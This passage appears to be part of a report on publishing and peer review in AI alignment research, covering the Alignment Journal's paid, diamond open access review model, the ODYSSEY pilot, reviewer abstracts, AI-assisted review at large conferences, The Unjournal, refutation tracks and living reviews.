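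The founders of the Alignment Journal expect it to be "diamond open access". The *Diamond Reviewer Pledge* from FORRT, a network that promotes open research, defines this as free for authors and readers, with scholars in charge. FORRT asks researchers to review at least one article a year for such journals, and cites an estimate that researchers in the United States gave $1.5 billion worth of time to peer review in 2020. Universities and the researchers themselves bear most of the cost of review. At the Alignment Journal, donors bear it instead, and the payments will stop if they lose interest.

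The founders expect that most reviewers at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and foreign students on study visas, won't be allowed to accept payment. They plan to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, which they admit is a weaker incentive. They also foresee arguments over whether a review deserved the higher rate, and editors favouring their friends.

### The ODYSSEY pilot

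The founders had already tried some of this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. The organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, they offered one reviewer another $100 to turn the review discussion into a public abstract. They estimated the cost at about $850 a paper, assuming 2.5 reviews averaging $300 each, plus the abstract.

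Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suggested tying payment to the whole exchange with authors, though they acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but found very little conflict. When they reported these results, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the participants what they thought of the scheme.

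A pilot like this can show that a procedure is workable, and in this one reviewers agreed to write public abstracts, authors accepted them, and the cost was modest. But without an unpaid comparison group, nobody knows whether the money made reviewers faster or more careful. They may have been prompt because they cared about the subject or knew the organisers. The organisers could offer payment to a random half of the reviewers and compare how long each half takes. They could also plant errors in a few manuscripts, as the *BMJ* did, and count how many each half finds.

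Other pilots of faster review have the same limit. Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, interviewed Daniel Gorelick, editor-in-chief of *Biology Open*, about a trial he calls "Fast & Fair peer review". In its title, he describes it as a pilot study that demonstrates feasibility, and "feasibility" accurately describes what this kind of evidence shows.

### What a reviewer abstract tells a reader

The reviewer abstract would help a newcomer more than any of the journal's other features. It appears beside the authors' own abstract and is 150–500 words long. ODYSSEY asked reviewers to cover the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers had to describe each weakness instead of just calling something weak, and to leave out any overall verdict, so that readers could judge for themselves.

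One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Aryeh Brill, presents a mathematical model of how general abilities develop as AI models grow. In the abstract, Brill reports that these abilities emerge abruptly at a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, agreed that this was the most important observation, but pointed out that nothing in the model learns, that it leaves out the amount of data and computing power, and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities should appear so suddenly. He thought it was still unclear whether this was a good model of general intelligence. From Brill's abstract alone, the neuroscientist could have taken this for a finding about real AI systems, but after reading Saurous's comments she would know that it is a result about simplified equations.

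The founders chose three abstracts to showcase the idea, so an average one may be less informative. Authors can also withdraw an accepted paper if they can't agree with the reviewer on the wording. That gives editors and reviewers a reason to soften the wording, since a withdrawal wastes everyone's work. Still, reviewers are more independent under this arrangement than the specialists who commented on Anthropic's global-workspace article, because an editor picks the reviewers, whose advice can prevent publication.

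Rejected papers get no abstract, so a reader who finds a rejected paper on arXiv won't see the reviewers' objections, even though a warning would help most with these papers. The journal publicly lists papers while they are under review, so a reader could notice that one had disappeared from the list but couldn't tell whether the editors had rejected it or the authors had withdrawn it.

### What the journal accepts

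The editors of *The Alignment Journal* announced on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). The journal's homepage then showed four papers under review and no published articles. Three of the papers are theoretical, including one on when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is fully trustworthy. The fourth surveys the limits of methods for controlling an AI far more capable than people. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Researchers can nominate themselves for the remaining places. This opening-day count gives a baseline for later comparison but doesn't show that reviewers are hard to find.

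The journal's founders have promised to publish data on turnaround times, reviewer workloads and author satisfaction. The turnaround times will show whether the journal is as fast as they hope, but not how well it catches mistakes.

Even if the Alignment Journal succeeds, it will review few of the headline results that bring newcomers to the field. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors expect to turn away benchmarks, most surveys, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Anthropic's article on the global workspace would probably need substantial new theory to qualify. The editors are also unlikely for now to review work in cognitive science or AI governance, the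 subjects closest to the neuroscientist and the ministry. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, so a paper like the one on emergent misalignment might fit.

The journal's rules on versions address several problems with lab-hosted pages. Authors must first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, so a laboratory that has published an article only on its own website has to create a dated public copy before it can get a review. The journal makes an exception for kinds of paper that the servers won't take, which lets the editors consider a survey before arXiv would accept it. The journal's version is final, and its founders plan to give it a DOI. If the authors haven't shared their code or data, the reviewer abstract should warn readers.

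The founders want web pages to be the main format, with PDFs as an alternative, though they may start with only PDFs. They don't plan to support interactive diagrams, which they think take too much work for a modest benefit. Leaving them out avoids much of the work that wore out Distill's editors and authors, but also gives up what made Distill's articles distinctive.

Authors may still hesitate to submit. The journal's version is final, so they can't publish the same work at ICML or NeurIPS, and a new journal's name counts for little in university hiring. The founders acknowledge this risk. They hope signed abstracts will give reviewers public credit, but a hiring committee may not know how to value them.

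Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. One of the eight senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of the seven advisers works on safety at OpenAI. The editors make the scholarly decisions, and an adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints about them. When the founders described their plans, they were still discussing a conflict-of-interest policy. A pooled fund for AI safety is paying for the first year. One of the founders said that money from AI companies would bring more risk of bias than it was worth.

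### AI tools in review

The founders intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, as long as they take responsibility for the result. They want software to suggest reviewers from other fields and, before a paper goes out for review, to flag errors that an editor can quickly check. They may also buy a report on each paper from a specialised AI service, for about $30 to $50. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it wouldn't shape their first impressions.

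Other venues oppose reviewers' use of AI, and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* prohibits it. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer who uploads a manuscript to an AI tool shares a confidential document, which the AI company might use in training. This objection matters less for the Alignment Journal, because its authors have already made their papers public.

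Two large conferences have tested AI tools on a scale that a new journal can't match. At ICLR 2025, the organisers had a language model read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and privately send the reviewers suggestions, for example where a comment was vague. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Reviewers who received suggestions also wrote longer and more substantial comments in the discussion with authors. Because the organisers chose the reviews at random, they had the comparison group that ODYSSEY lacked. But the revised reviews didn't necessarily catch more errors, even though people preferred them.

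AAAI-26, another large conference, gave all 22,977 papers that went to full review one AI-written review, clearly labelled and without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, 49% said it had missed problems that people would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The reviews cost less than $1 a paper and were ready within a day, so an author could easily get one before posting a preprint. A newcomer would still have to judge whether its criticisms were right, since the reviews sometimes misinterpreted the paper or focused on minor details.

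An automated journal called *Mirror* publishes interpretability research that language models carry out and write up. Newcomers should be careful about counting its papers as independent support for a result, because models may share the same errors.

### Public evaluations without a journal

Experts can also evaluate a paper publicly while it stays where it was posted. According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, The Unjournal commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research that could inform important decisions. It covers mostly economics and other quantitative social science, but also AI governance. Its staff and volunteers rate how much each paper deserves an evaluation, and its website can hide existing scores until a rater has entered their own.

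This approach suits web publications well. In April, The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) asked members whether they should still evaluate "How Well Does RL Scale?", a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning. A journal probably wouldn't review a post that its author hadn't submitted. The same discussion asked whether The Unjournal should cover more technical AI safety work without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Until it expands that coverage, this kind of evaluation is more likely to help the statistician than the neuroscientist.

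The Unjournal has also compared its human evaluators with language models on roughly 33 to 45 papers. The strongest models' overall ratings agreed with the human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with one another. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample. Agreement among human reviewers is also a low standard, since they often disagree.

### Refutations

In 2025, researchers proposed that machine learning conferences create a separate track for refutations and critiques. Chandak and colleagues, for example, published their objection to work on random rewards as a web post, where a reader of the original papers might never find it. In existing conference tracks, a critique has to compete with new methods, and reviewers may see it as unoriginal. A dedicated track would give critics a publication they can show employers and give readers a place to look for critiques.

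A track for critiques would need reviewers who understand the disputed paper, and the people who understand it best are often its authors or their rivals. The original authors should be able to reply, but not to decide whether the critique appears. Critics might also target famous papers over trivial mistakes to get attention. Organisers could require that a critique affect a paper's main claim, though reviewers would then have to agree on what that claim was.

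The Alignment Journal's editors say they want more negative results, including refutations of published work and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. When the founders announced the journal, however, they had no plans to support replications of experiments, and one of them suggested that replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The attempts to repeat Anthropic's results on open models are a good reason to disagree, because some of the findings held, others didn't, and nobody could have told which from the article alone. A replication like these that made no broader theoretical point would probably still end up on a blog.

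### Living reviews

A living review is a survey article that its authors keep up to date by searching for new evidence on a regular schedule and issuing a new version when the findings change. The practice comes from medicine, but the need is greater in AI safety, where surveys go out of date sooner.

The routine part of keeping a survey current is manageable. Reading the abstracts in a subfield with 200 papers a month would take about five hours a month, or ten if two people checked each paper. Reading the important papers and rewriting the survey would take much longer, and the work would have to continue as new papers appeared. A university is likely to count the survey as one publication however often it is revised. The International AI Safety Report has kept to a schedule, but with government support that most survey teams lack.

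Before relying on a survey described as living, a newcomer should check when the literature was last searched. She also needs access to old versions, since a colleague may have cited one. arXiv keeps numbered versions, but now requires computer science surveys to pass peer review before it posts them. The Alignment Journal never changes articles after publication, so it could publish a living review only by treating each update as a new article.
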